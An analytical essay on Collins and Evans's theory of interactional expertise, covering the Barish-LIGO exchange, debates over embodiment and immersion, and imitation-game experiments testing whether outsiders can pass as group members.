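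Critics and panel members are harder to classify, because they do need to understand the field and their judgements affect what it produces. Literary critics are the hardest case because their work is largely talking and writing about books, which makes their ability to do it difficult to separate from interactional expertise, or fluency in a field's language. Collins and colleagues admit that they have not resolved this, and that peer reviewers and committee members raise a similar problem. They call such cases philosophically irritating but see no serious practical harm in leaving them unresolved.

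Whether committee members have contributory or only interactional expertise matters in practice, because Collins and colleagues also say that people with only interactional expertise should often not have the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. If committee members have only interactional expertise, this principle is a reason against giving such power to people who already help decide which experiments go ahead. If their judgements count as contributory expertise, a person can contribute to a science through talk alone, and the ability to carry out its experiments or develop its theories no longer separates contributory from interactional experts.

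## Interactional expertise: understanding a practice through talk

Project managers and members of grant panels judge work they do not do themselves. Collins and Evans attribute this ability to interactional expertise, or fluency in the field's spoken language. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places it between knowledge that people can state as propositions and bodily skill.

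Collins first noticed the ability in himself. From the mid-1990s he travelled to most of the world's conferences on gravitational waves and emailed physicists constantly. By the end of the decade he could hold technical conversations with them, although he had never built apparatus, done calculations for the field or helped write a paper. He also tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by immersing himself in specialists' talk, but he failed.

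### What the term covers

Collins describes interactional expertise as "walking the talk", because a fluent speaker can make sound technical judgements as well as use the right words. The phrase plays on "talk the talk", which usually implies that someone can't "walk the walk". In a conversation about a physics detector, a person with interactional expertise can respond to a new point and notice when an answer leaves something out, while someone who has only picked up phrases can just repeat what physicists say.

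Reading does not produce this fluency, because papers leave out what specialists tell one another, such as which publications to ignore. But fluency does not give a person contributory expertise. For example, talking to cyclists can teach someone a lot about cycling, but not how to ride a bicycle.

In 2002, Collins and Evans used the term "interactional expertise" with outsiders such as sociologists in mind. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they widened it to cover anyone who can speak a practice language, the way of talking that belongs to a particular set of practices, such as gravitational-wave physics or tennis. This includes contributory experts, who need the language to learn their craft. Someone who has the language but no contributory expertise in the field is a special interactional expert, such as Collins in gravitational-wave physics or a coach who has never played the sport.

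Collins and Evans also use the term "ubiquitous interactional expertise" for the understanding that large social groups have of one another. Men and women cannot share all of each other's experiences, but in societies where they talk constantly, they understand enough to coordinate their lives. Where they live more separately, they may have to rely on strict rules for how to treat each other.

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) draws from this the controversial conclusion that a white person could in principle learn enough from immersion in a black community to represent it as knowledgeably as someone born into it. His example is an idealised, honest version of Rachel Dolezal, a white American who pretended to be black and led a local branch of a civil rights organisation. He does not defend Dolezal's deception or claim that she had the necessary knowledge. A critic of his draft objected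 that real immersion would require suffering racism. Collins replies that fluent talk conveys much more than a set of propositions, but he doubts that it lets anyone imagine certain bodily experiences, such as giving birth or suffering torture. He avoids the question of whether a person can understand such an experience without being able to imagine it by defining understanding as the ability to answer questions as well as someone who has had the experience.

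### Why talk might be enough

The argument for interactional expertise starts from the idea that groups develop a language out of what their members do together. There would be no tennis talk if nobody had ever played tennis. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers need bodies to be intelligent, gave the lion's body as the reason. A lion's knees do not bend as ours do, so it would not share our concept of a chair.

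Collins agreed that a society of lions would have no word for chairs, but he argued that a talking lion cub raised by people would learn to recognise chairs from the conversation around it, even though its legs are not suited to sitting in one. Collins and Evans call the idea behind this reply the separation principle. A group needs both practice and language to create its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through language alone. For example, most people know about germs and understand why surgeons scrub their hands, though they have never prepared for an operation themselves.

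The last step in the argument is the claim that fluency brings enough understanding for technical judgement. Collins supports this claim with the division of labour in science. Each specialist in gravitational-wave physics practises one or two narrow skills but has to coordinate with people who practise many others, which they do by talking. Compared with any one specialist, an outsider who learns the language therefore lacks only that specialist's one or two skills. Collins also sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where members made technical decisions by talking. They did no calculations or experiments there, and at most reported the results of earlier ones.

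This makes the outsider's disadvantage look smaller than it is. A specialist in mirror suspensions may never have worked on lasers, but she has usually had years of training in physics, including its mathematics, which may help her follow colleagues who have. According to an abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins read a passage of physics with and without working through the mathematics, and asked physicists how much of the mathematics they had followed in the last paper they read. He concluded that not every physicist has to be an accomplished mathematician. But a physicist who skips the equations can usually go back to them if something seems wrong.

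In *Expertise and Society*, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson asks how immersion in language produces expertise at all. Collins answers that speaking is a practice full of tacit knowledge, and that learners pick up much of what they know from how people use words and when they stay silent. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, make this more precise by using Collins's distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is somatic, like a cyclist's balance, and some is merely unstated, like a trick that nobody has bothered to write down. The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a group, and people acquire it only by joining in the group's life. It includes a sense of which problems matter and what would count as an answer. Conversation could plausibly pass on collective knowledge and unstated tricks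 but not somatic skill, which would explain why an interactional expert can judge an experiment but not carry it out.

Collins and Evans also make a much bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. A person with as much interactional expertise as possible, they propose, is in principle indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test by language alone. They offered this as what the philosopher Karl Popper called a bold conjecture, a claim made so that people will try to refute it. They did not really believe it, and were surprised when experiments with blind people did not reveal its limit.

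They acknowledge that the hypothesis is hard to test. People may fail because they had too little opportunity to learn the language, or pass because they learned from more than talk. A defender can therefore explain away almost any failure as a lack of immersion, which is a serious weakness in a claim that is meant to be open to refutation. The case for letting interactional experts judge technical work does not depend on the hypothesis, because a manager can make good decisions about a detector even if a determined questioner could tell that she had never built one.

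### Collins's argument with Barry Barish

A heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, is the most detailed published example of what interactional expertise lets a person do. LIGO, an American project, was building gravitational-wave detectors with arms 4 kilometres long. Each detector is an interferometer, which splits a laser beam, sends the light down two arms at right angles and compares the light that returns. A gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, and other disturbances, called noise, can hide the change.

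LIGO's scientists had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Using arguments from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins told Barish that he did not know enough about noise to build the big machines with confidence, at a cost of $100 million. Collins said the project needed more fundamental research first.

Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough. It could measure a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. A gravitational wave changes the length of an arm by a fixed fraction, called the strain, so the same wave moves the end of a 4-kilometre arm 100 times as far as the end of a 40-metre arm. If the smallest measurable movement stays the same, the longer instrument can therefore detect a strain 100 times smaller. Barish said this would bring LIGO to its design sensitivity of 10⁻²¹. (The annotated transcript gives this figure as a displacement rather than a strain, which seems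 to be a slip, since longer arms don't make smaller movements measurable.) He said there might be unexplained noise of a factor of two, but nothing like a factor of 20.

If Barish was right, there was nothing more to learn from the prototype and Spero was wrong. In his notes to the transcript, Collins challenges readers to stop here and work out what he should say next. Those who can't, he says, have less interactional expertise than he has, even if his clear explanations have made them feel they understand the physics.

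Collins asked what configuration the prototype had run in and whether it was power-recycled. Power-recycling sends light that would otherwise leave the interferometer back into it, so that more light circulates in the arms. Barish said the prototype had not used it. Collins then asked why LIGO needed power-recycling if extra length was enough to reach the target. Barish explained that the larger instrument needed more light to reduce shot noise, which comes from random variation in the number of photons that arrive.

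So LIGO would differ from the prototype in configuration as well as length, and its scientists had not fully explored the new configuration. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish said "Of course", but he called this technical noise, which takes boring, hard work to remove, and said fundamental noise was a different matter. Collins told him that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had said unexpected noise appeared whenever anyone changed the configuration. Barish said that was technical noise too.

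To ask his question, Collins had to know that LIGO would use power-recycling and that a change in the optics can bring new noise. He also had to see that these facts together left a gap in an argument that sounded complete. He did not have to align a mirror or calculate the shot noise. He could have learned about the power-recycling from published designs, but people learn about doubts like Spero's and Vogt's by talking to insiders.

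The transcript is good evidence that Collins could follow a technical argument and find its weak point, but weaker evidence that he could judge who was right. He had started from Spero's case, so he was partly passing one physicist's objection on to another. Once Barish replied that the remaining noise was only technical, Collins had to weigh Vogt's experience against Barish's confidence. He was then in much the same position as Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts, though he understood the disagreement far better.

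Collins did not think his performance entitled him to a share in the decision. Barish would act on his own judgement and had to take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. Scientists know they may be wrong, and they have already discounted their uncertainties when they decide to go ahead. Collins and Evans say the reason for leaving such decisions to the core-set is sociological and unrelated to how much an interactional expert understands.

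This reason justifies excluding Collins, but not interactional experts in general. It would also exclude an excellent physicist with no responsibility for LIGO, and it would no longer exclude Collins if he took charge of the project. Collins says that interactional expertise is the main part of what managers of large projects know, and those managers have the power to decide.

Collins allowed for a possible exception when the public has a stake in the science. He imagined a case in which strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near overhead power lines. Collins and Evans say that even then physicists should not change their minds about whether they had detected such waves. But someone with interactional expertise might persuade them to describe their uncertainty differently to politicians, because a doubt too small to justify more research in physics could still justify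 caution when people might die.

### Madeleine and the body

Dreyfus rejected the separation principle because he thought people understand a practice through their own bodies. According to Collins, this led Dreyfus to insist that sports coaches and commentators could not do their jobs unless they had played at the highest level. *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (Collins, 2016) argues that the philosophers' emphasis on the body distracts from socialisation. Collins finds it useful to think about a socialised agent without a body, but cannot imagine a human being with a body and no socialisation.

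Much of the dispute concerns Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in a 1985 book. She was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet Sacks reported that she spoke fluently. Doug Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could learn language without using a normal body, a computer could too. Collins agreed that her case showed how much a person could learn from conversation, but he denied that computers could be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

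Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back and a sense of where things were. In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Selinger also argued that anyone with a body can extrapolate from activities they have experienced to others they have not. Collins objects that, without some limit on extrapolation, practising anything would let a person understand everything.

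Schilhab (2013) offers a way to set such a limit. On her account, people learning a specialist language understand new expressions by imaginatively re-enacting concrete experiences they have already had. Someone who has hung a heavy picture on a wire, for example, can draw on that experience when physicists talk about suspending a mirror. This account is compatible with the separation principle for most outsiders, who bring a lifetime of bodily experience to any new field. It makes Madeleine a harder case, because she had much less bodily experience to draw on.

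Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who later worked with Dreyfus, and his co-author Lima argue that Madeleine had more bodily and social experience than Collins supposed. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) quote their description of her as a fully fledged social being who took part in life as a daughter and a friend. She felt hunger and affection, and other people fed, washed and carried her. Collins and Evans accept this description for the sake of argument and concede that it undermines their use of Madeleine to show that a person needs only enough of a body to process speech. But they ask how she came to understand other people's lives, which were so unlike hers, if she didn't learn about them from conversation.

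This is a good reply, but the case is weak evidence for either side. Collins and Evans themselves say that Sacks is not a reliable source on the point, because he was writing for another purpose. Nobody tested how well Madeleine understood the practices she could talk about.

Collins has since called his support for Lenat "over-hasty". He now distinguishes a person's individual body from the typical body of the species and from a generalised body, which has senses such as touch and a feeling for up and down. Madeleine's individual body was very unusual, but she had a human brain, which had evolved along with the typical human body. Collins admits that his talking lion was fanciful, since cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human conversation and never learn to speak. He also accepts that a computer might need something like a generalised body, though he thinks nobody has shown that it would.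 He still maintains that any human with enough individual ability can in principle learn any human group's language and understand its practices.

Collins and Evans had already made another concession in a footnote to their 2015 paper, where they say that the strong interactional hypothesis needs modification because certain congenital conditions affect early brain development. Collins later listed a wrongly developed brain among the obstacles to interactional expertise, and gave the example of a feral child who has not learned language by the necessary age. He thinks adults beyond a certain age may also be unable to become fluent in some esoteric fields.

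These concessions limit the hypothesis to people whose brains developed in a way that lets them learn the language in question. They also complicate the evidence, since people with disabilities from birth provide the best test of whether someone can understand a practice without taking part in it. If such a person fails the test, the cause may be a lack of bodily experience or the condition's effect on brain development, and the test alone cannot show which.

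### How much contact with the practice people need

Ribeiro bases his objection to interactional expertise on a study of three interpreters who had worked between Japanese and Portuguese for more than 30 years while a steel company in Japan transferred technology to one in Brazil. The interpreters had to understand steel-making, but they did not learn about it from talk alone, because their job often took them close to the work.

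*Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (Ribeiro, 2013) sets out a framework for training programmes that also specifies what people can do if they have learned through language alone. It distinguishes them from people who have also seen the practice at close quarters, which Ribeiro calls physical contiguity, and from people who have done the work. Ribeiro and Lima later argued that the type of immersion determines what a person can understand, and said there was "not a single example" of interactional expertise acquired purely through language.

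Collins and Evans agree that seeing a practice helps people learn its language, but deny that it is necessary. Ribeiro and Lima's trainees unsurprisingly found visits to their future workplace useful, but nobody had tried giving them a much longer immersion in talk instead. A sociologist who wants to learn a field goes to the experts, who are usually at work, so examples of learning from talk alone are bound to be rare. Collins and Evans consider their experiments with blind people the closest to such an example.

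They also question what physical proximity to the work contributes. Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, had never visited the South Pole. He had often visited the laboratory near his university in Wisconsin where engineers built most of the apparatus, but he said he went there to talk to them. A visitor to one of LIGO's sites sees miles of concrete covers and steel tubes, but learns almost nothing from them about how to detect a gravitational wave.

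Their best example comes from TAMA, a Japanese interferometer with 100-metre arms. TAMA had unexplained noise, and many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the tube that enclosed the beam. Collins's host in Tokyo told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. At a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins. Collins told him about the shaking, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he had shaken the tube himself, but he and Evans say it makes no difference, because Sanders certainly hadn't.

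The story shows that words alone can correct a physicist's understanding of an instrument. But Sanders already knew a lot about interferometers and could see at once why the shaking mattered. The same description might mean little to someone who had never worked near one. Neither Ribeiro and Lima nor Collins and Evans have settled whether talk is enough for someone who starts with no practical experience of anything similar. The dispute matters less than it seems for choosing a judge of technical work, since almost anyone who spends years among specialists will see them at work.

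### How strictly to define it

Collins and Evans have not defined interactional expertise consistently. In 2002 they defined it as enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". In 2007 they defined it as expertise in a field's language "in the absence of expertise in its practice", which excludes every practitioner. Since 2011 their definition has included all practitioners. Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction between the two kinds of expertise fruitful but complains of "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness". This complaint is plainly right about the definitions.

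Goddiksen also proposes changes that Collins and Evans's allies reject. One is to separate interactional expertise from "imitational expertise", the ability to pass an imitation game. In this game, a judge questions two hidden people, a member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Goddiksen argues that someone might interact well with specialists while attaching different meanings to their words. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that such a person lacks interactional expertise, which requires shared meanings, though they accept that groups can collaborate without it.

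Goddiksen also argues that students can gain a basic form of interactional expertise in classrooms, often from teaching assistants, and perhaps from reading alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept that learners pass through a stage of limited competence that helps them follow experts' talk, but insist that full interactional expertise needs immersion, because only members of the research community can pass on its collective tacit knowledge. Collins and Evans add that classrooms teach fluency in science as teachers present it, which differs from the language of frontier research.

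In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) want a looser definition so that more people can take part in science. They think Collins and Evans have come to treat passing an imitation game as the mark of interactional expertise. The AIDS activists who helped to change drug trials might well have failed this test, because they criticised the medical establishment and may not have talked like people with a scientific education. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university post, like the physicists he imitated. Plaisance and Kennedy argue that outsiders are most useful when they bring assumptions that specialists don't share, and that testing how closely they resemble specialists puts them at a disadvantage. They would go back to asking whether a person can interact interestingly and fruitfully with contributory experts.

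Collins and Evans deny that a person must pass an imitation game to have interactional expertise, and had said in 2006 that the game might set an impossibly high standard. But they fear that a looser definition would produce "interactional expertise lite", which people could claim without having learned the field. Their example is the campaign against the MMR vaccine. Parents who saw their children develop symptoms of autism soon after vaccination had a vivid experience and an enormous stake, but these did not enable them to judge whether the vaccine was the cause.

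This reply is not entirely fair to Plaisance and Kennedy, who also require fluency and immersion among specialists, and so would not count a typical MMR parent as an interactional expert either. Collins and Evans make a stronger point when they ask how others can tell whether someone meets these requirements. Campaigners often believe they are fluent when they are not. But if specialists decide who is interesting to talk to, they may dismiss the critics Plaisance and Kennedy want them to hear.

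The definition can also become too broad and take in too many kinds of professional. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a separate category for humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists and raise ethical questions. They need to know enough to ask useful questions as the work goes on, but they don't need to be fully fluent. A separate name for this ability seems better than a looser definition, because it recognises what these scholars contribute without implying that they can judge the science.

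Watson doubts that all contributory experts have interactional expertise. A world-class pianist, for example, may talk about music badly. Collins and Evans reply that such a person has interactional expertise but lacks the reflective or interactive ability to display it. This reply protects the rule that every practitioner has interactional expertise, but makes it hard to check, because poor talk no longer counts as evidence against it.

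Collins and Evans suggest several questions for anyone who claims interactional expertise without being a practitioner. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imagined one under ideal conditions, and would the likely failures matter for the purpose at hand? How long has the person spent talking with the core group of specialists? Does the person know, without having it explained, which publications the specialists take seriously? Collins and Evans also ask whether the claimant's definition ever excludes anyone, and in particular how it would apply to the MMR campaign.

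A novice could find out how long someone has spent among specialists, but time alone is weak evidence, as Collins's failure with semiconductors shows. To check the person's fluency or knowledge of the literature, the novice would need help from someone who knows the field.

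## Imitation games that test interactional expertise

Specialists can check an outsider's fluency by asking questions, but knowing who is answering may affect their judgement, so Collins and Evans hide the outsider. Their imitation game adapts the parlour game that gave the mathematician Alan Turing the idea for his 1950 test of machine intelligence. In the parlour game, a judge put written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman, one of whom was pretending to be the other. Collins ran games like this in the late 1980s to try to prove that women are better than men at spotting a man pretending to be a woman, but he failed. In 2004, he and Evans began using them to test interactional expertise.

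### How a game works

*Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, which has three players. The judge and the non-pretender both belong to a particular group, for example blind people. The pretender is an outsider who answers as if he or she belonged. The judge makes up a question, both players answer it, and the judge compares the answers without knowing who wrote which. The judge then guesses which player is the pretender, rates confidence in the guess from 1 to 4, and gives a reason. Judges typically ask six to eight questions, which they write themselves because members of a group have a good idea of what outsiders get wrong.

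If the judges can't identify the pretenders, the pretenders may be fluent, or the judges may have asked questions that anyone could answer. To find out which, researchers need control games in which the pretenders have had no immersion in the group. If judges catch those pretenders but miss the immersed ones, the questions were hard enough, and immersion probably explains the difference.

Collins and Evans usually reverse the roles as a control. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk with blind people, so the blind should pass as sighted more often than the sighted pass as blind. But reversing the roles also changes the judges and their questions. Blind judges may come up with hard questions about blindness more easily than sighted judges do about sight, which they rarely have to think about. A stricter control would keep the same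 judges and questions and change only the pretenders.

The Cardiff group scores judges with what it calls the Identification Ratio:

Identification Ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)

Guesses with a confidence of 3 or 4 count as right or wrong, and those with a confidence of 1 or 2 count as "don't know". The pretenders' pass rate is 1 minus the ratio, written as a percentage.

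In an example with invented numbers, 50 judges question pretenders who have had no immersion. Thirty-six judges are confident and right, 4 are confident and wrong, and 10 are unsure. The ratio is (36 − 4) ÷ 50 = 0.64, so the pass rate is 36%. Another 50 judges question immersed pretenders, and 14 are confident and right, 11 are confident and wrong, and 25 are unsure. The ratio is (14 − 11) ÷ 50 = 0.06, so the pass rate is 94%.

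The pass rate offsets right guesses with wrong ones, so it is not the share of pretenders who fooled their judge. It does this because people who guess at random are right about as often as they are wrong. In the second set of invented games, 14 of the 50 judges confidently picked out the pretender, but the 11 wrong guesses cancel most of those. The score also depends on how cautious the judges are. If 20 of the 36 successful judges in the first set had made the same guesses but rated their confidence at 2, the pass rate would have risen from 36% to 76%.

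### Colour, pitch and blindness

In 2006, Collins, Evans and two colleagues published the first experiments, which tested colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. According to Cardiff University's summary, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it. The researchers' explanation was that colour-blind people had heard others talk about colour all their lives, while people without perfect pitch rarely talk about it with the few who have it. Collins implies that the results also came out as expected when the groups swapped roles. The experiments used small numbers of people.

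The group then tested people who had been blind from a very early age. The players sat apart and exchanged text messages. Collins reports that the blind were far better at passing as sighted than the sighted were at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%.

The psychologists Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) later got a different result. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, they point out that the same person could be a judge in one game and a pretender in another in the Cardiff experiment, but the analysis treated their results as independent. They designed a version with fixed roles and a single task. Eight blind and eight sighted people each described aloud how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, pretending to be sighted, talked about making eye contact with the driver of a turning car.

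This produced 32 descriptions. Another 221 judges saw them one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who had little contact with the blind, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The table gives each group's d′, a score that is 0 when judges do no better than chance and rises as they get better at telling genuine descriptions from pretence.

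| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretend to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretend to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (consistent with chance) |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Sighted judges detected blind pretenders, which Arsal and colleagues had not expected. The researchers suggest that Dreyfus may have been right that people cannot fully understand an activity they are physically unable to carry out. A defender of Collins and Evans could reply that sighted people seldom discuss how they look at traffic, so a lifetime of talking with them would not teach a blind person much about it. This reply is plausible, but replies like it make the strong interactional hypothesis hard to refute.

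The two experiments' results for blind pretenders differ less than they seem to. If Collins's 86% is a pass rate of the kind defined above, confident right guesses slightly outnumbered wrong ones in his experiment too, and an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.67 would be right only about 63% of the time. The results differ more for sighted pretenders. Blind judges in Cardiff caught nearly all of them, but an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.94 would be right only about 68% of the time. Arsal and colleagues' judges could not ask questions, which probably explains much of this difference.

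Their study has weaknesses too. The blind participants always gave their truthful description first, while the sighted participants always pretended first. Blind participants' truthful descriptions also averaged 338 words, against 184 for sighted participants' imitations, so judges may have used length as a clue. Length cannot explain how sighted judges detected blind pretenders, because the pretenders' descriptions were about as long as the genuine ones.

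The specialists' scores also cast doubt on the idea that contact with a group brings understanding of it. The specialists had worked in their profession for 13 years on average, yet they were not significantly better than other sighted people at spotting a sighted person pretending to be blind. They may have been slightly better, and the experiment did not test how well they could pass as blind.

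A study of midwifery gave a similar result to the street-crossing experiment. In *The midwife case*, Schilhab, Fridgeirsdottir and Allerup (2010) used imitation games to test whether bodily experience affects how people talk about the work. They concluded that personal experience affects people's language, and that practitioners notice the difference.

### Collins as a gravitational-wave physicist

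The best-known game tested Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, through a go-between who concealed their identities. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and two thought he was the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) gives these figures, which match those in *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency's summary of the report in *Nature*. The group's formula gives an Identification Ratio of (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22, which makes the pass rate 122%. *Nature* ran a headline saying that a sociologist had fooled the judges, but Collins insists that the test demonstrated real understanding and was not a hoax.

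Collins and Evans acknowledge that the test had several restrictions. They banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the players' doctorates, and the judges had to concentrate on the technical content. Removing biographical clues makes sense because they have nothing to do with understanding physics, but banning mathematics is harder to justify. The reviewer for Physics World objected that a mathematical problem would surely expose the sociologist, and an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. Collins's pass is therefore evidence about the part of physics that people can discuss in words.

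The nine verdicts are also weaker evidence than nine separate games would be, because every judge read the same two sets of answers. If the one real physicist had written unusually vague answers, all nine judges would have found the choice harder. The judges could not ask follow-up questions. We also cannot tell from the verdicts alone how well someone without Collins's immersion would have done on the same questions.

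A second test, in 2015, provided that comparison. Collins had been attending only about one meeting a year and wanted to know how much of his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions, including how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies and what it would mean if detectors ran for five years and found nothing. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work.

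The markers received all 72 answers in random order. They did not have to guess who had written each one, only to mark it from 1 (the writer does not know gravitational-wave physics) to 4 (the writer knows it). The maximum total was 32, and the table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
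|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

Specialists in the field gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave one another. They gave the astronomers and astrophysicists much lower marks, although these people worked in the same department as gravitational-wave physicists. The best scorer among them had learned about the subject from seminars, papers read for review and policy committees, and popular articles. Comparing Collins with them is a much better control than reversing the roles, because everyone answered the same questions for the same markers. The result is good evidence that Collins had learned something specific to the field that a general training in physics does not provide, though the groups were very small.

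The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave everyone about the same mark. Collins concludes that all experts look the same to the public. Two markers are too few to prove this, but the result fits Goldman's account of a novice who cannot tell whether an expert's claims are true.

Collins later asked two physicists from another university, where gravitational waves were not a central concern, to mark the answers. One gave every group nearly the same mark. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins 19, about the same as the remaining groups. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that style may have influenced the marking. This is only one marker, but if he is right, style could also have affected the other results.

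### Marking as a test of judgement

The last column of the table comes closest to a direct test of Collins's technical judgement, because he had to judge other people's answers. He separated specialists from everyone else much as the physicists did. He also gave his own answers the highest mark. He had written them four months earlier and recognised only two, but he naturally tended to agree with what he had written.

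When Collins looked into why he had marked the physicists down, he found one careless mark and two answers he had misjudged because his knowledge was out of date. One of the misjudged answers concerned the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector. A detector's mirrors respond to small changes in the gravitational pull of their surroundings, an effect known as gravity gradients. Collins believed the effect came mostly from changes in air density and that a shallow tunnel would reduce it, which had been the accepted view about a decade earlier. Physicists had since found that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which a detector can escape only at much greater depth.

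Collins thought he was right and the physicists were all wrong, and he discovered his mistake only after many enquiries. His total of 25 does not reflect this. An outsider can sound like a specialist on most questions and still confidently reject a correct answer to one that a decision might depend on.

Collins says that a short conversation could have corrected such technical mistakes. But he no longer knew many of the people in the field well enough to tell how seriously to take what they said, and he says that knowledge would take years to recover. Of the 45 people who wrote emails over two days about the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he roughly knew only 20. The eight questions did not test this kind of knowledge.

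### Comparing whole countries

From 2011 to 2016 the European Research Council paid €2.26 million for imitation games on a much larger scale, to measure how well groups understand one another in different societies. The planned topics were gender, ethnic minorities, religion and sexuality, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The Cardiff group thought its Identification Ratio might be the first new kind of quantitative measure in social science since the survey.

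Up to 24 people played in the larger games, each as judge in one game, pretender in another and non-pretender in a third. The researchers later split the process into stages. The first judges only produced questions, a much larger number of pretenders answered them, and new judges compared those answers with the genuine ones. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* says this improved the statistics, but the data were still noisy and harder to interpret than expected. The researchers decided to accept only results they could repeat at least once.

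Evans and colleagues describe such a test in seven European countries, in which non-religious people pretended to be practising Christians. In surveys, 85% of people in Poland and 75% in Italy said religion was important in their lives, compared with 30% to 45% in Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The researchers predicted that pretenders would do better in Poland and Italy, where even non-religious people see a lot of religious life. They repeated the games about a year later and concluded that the results fitted the prediction and had replicated, despite some anomalies.

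In South Africa, white people were better at passing as black than black people were at passing as white. The group had expected the opposite because of what others had written about the United States. Collins suggests that changing power relations may be responsible. In some places, the group also found more tolerance of minorities than it expected, and it later decided that its expectations had been wrong.

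That may well be true, but it makes the method hard to check. Evans and colleagues recognise the problem, which Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Researchers can tell whether a new instrument works only if they know what result it should give, and here they were using the instrument to find out. Repeating a game can show that a result was not a fluke, but not whether the game measures understanding or something correlated with it, such as how varied the genuine members' answers are. A pretender's answer is less likely to stand out when those answers vary widely.

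### Therapists and patients

In medicine, researchers have used the game to find out what people misunderstand about one another. In *Understanding each other in the medical encounter*, Wehrens and Walters (2017) ran 12 games in one afternoon with eight people who had eating disorders and six therapists. In some games therapists answered as if they had an eating disorder, and in others patients answered as if they were therapists. The games took about 90 minutes on average, and discussion groups followed.

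Wehrens and Walters found that each side understood some parts of the other's experience and had difficulty with others. They recommend the game as a "can opener" for finding out what matters to each group, and they did not try to certify any therapist as fluent. This seems a good use of the game, because the judges' questions and reasons can reveal a specific misunderstanding even when there are too few games for a reliable score. Evans used imitation games in a course on social research methods, which led the Cardiff group to start studying sexuality and religion.

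### What a pass shows

A pass shows that particular judges, with the questions they had, could not tell a pretender from a genuine member. Most of the experiments produced only group averages, which Collins and Evans say show nothing about what any individual can do. For example, blind people scored high as a group, but this does not mean that a particular blind person understands sight. Collins is one of the few people who have passed as individuals.

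Even an individual pass does not directly show that someone's technical judgements are right. Judges compare the pretender with a practitioner, so a pretender who repeats a mistake that all practitioners make will pass, and one who corrects it may fail. The questions also tend to have answers that practitioners agree on. But in the argument with Barry Barish about noise in LIGO's detectors, the physicists disagreed, and Collins had to decide which objections still mattered.

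The Physics World reviewer thinks that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the game, because the physicist has experience of handling data and instruments. The 2015 marks are some evidence against this, since the astronomers and astrophysicists knew much less about the field than Collins did. But the players only had to answer questions about the field, which is a different task from finding a mistake in a paper.

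A more direct test would give practitioners, interactional experts and outsiders the same papers, some with planted errors, and count how many errors each group found. Another would ask all three groups to predict the results of unfinished experiments. Both tests would score people on accuracy rather than on how closely they resemble practitioners.

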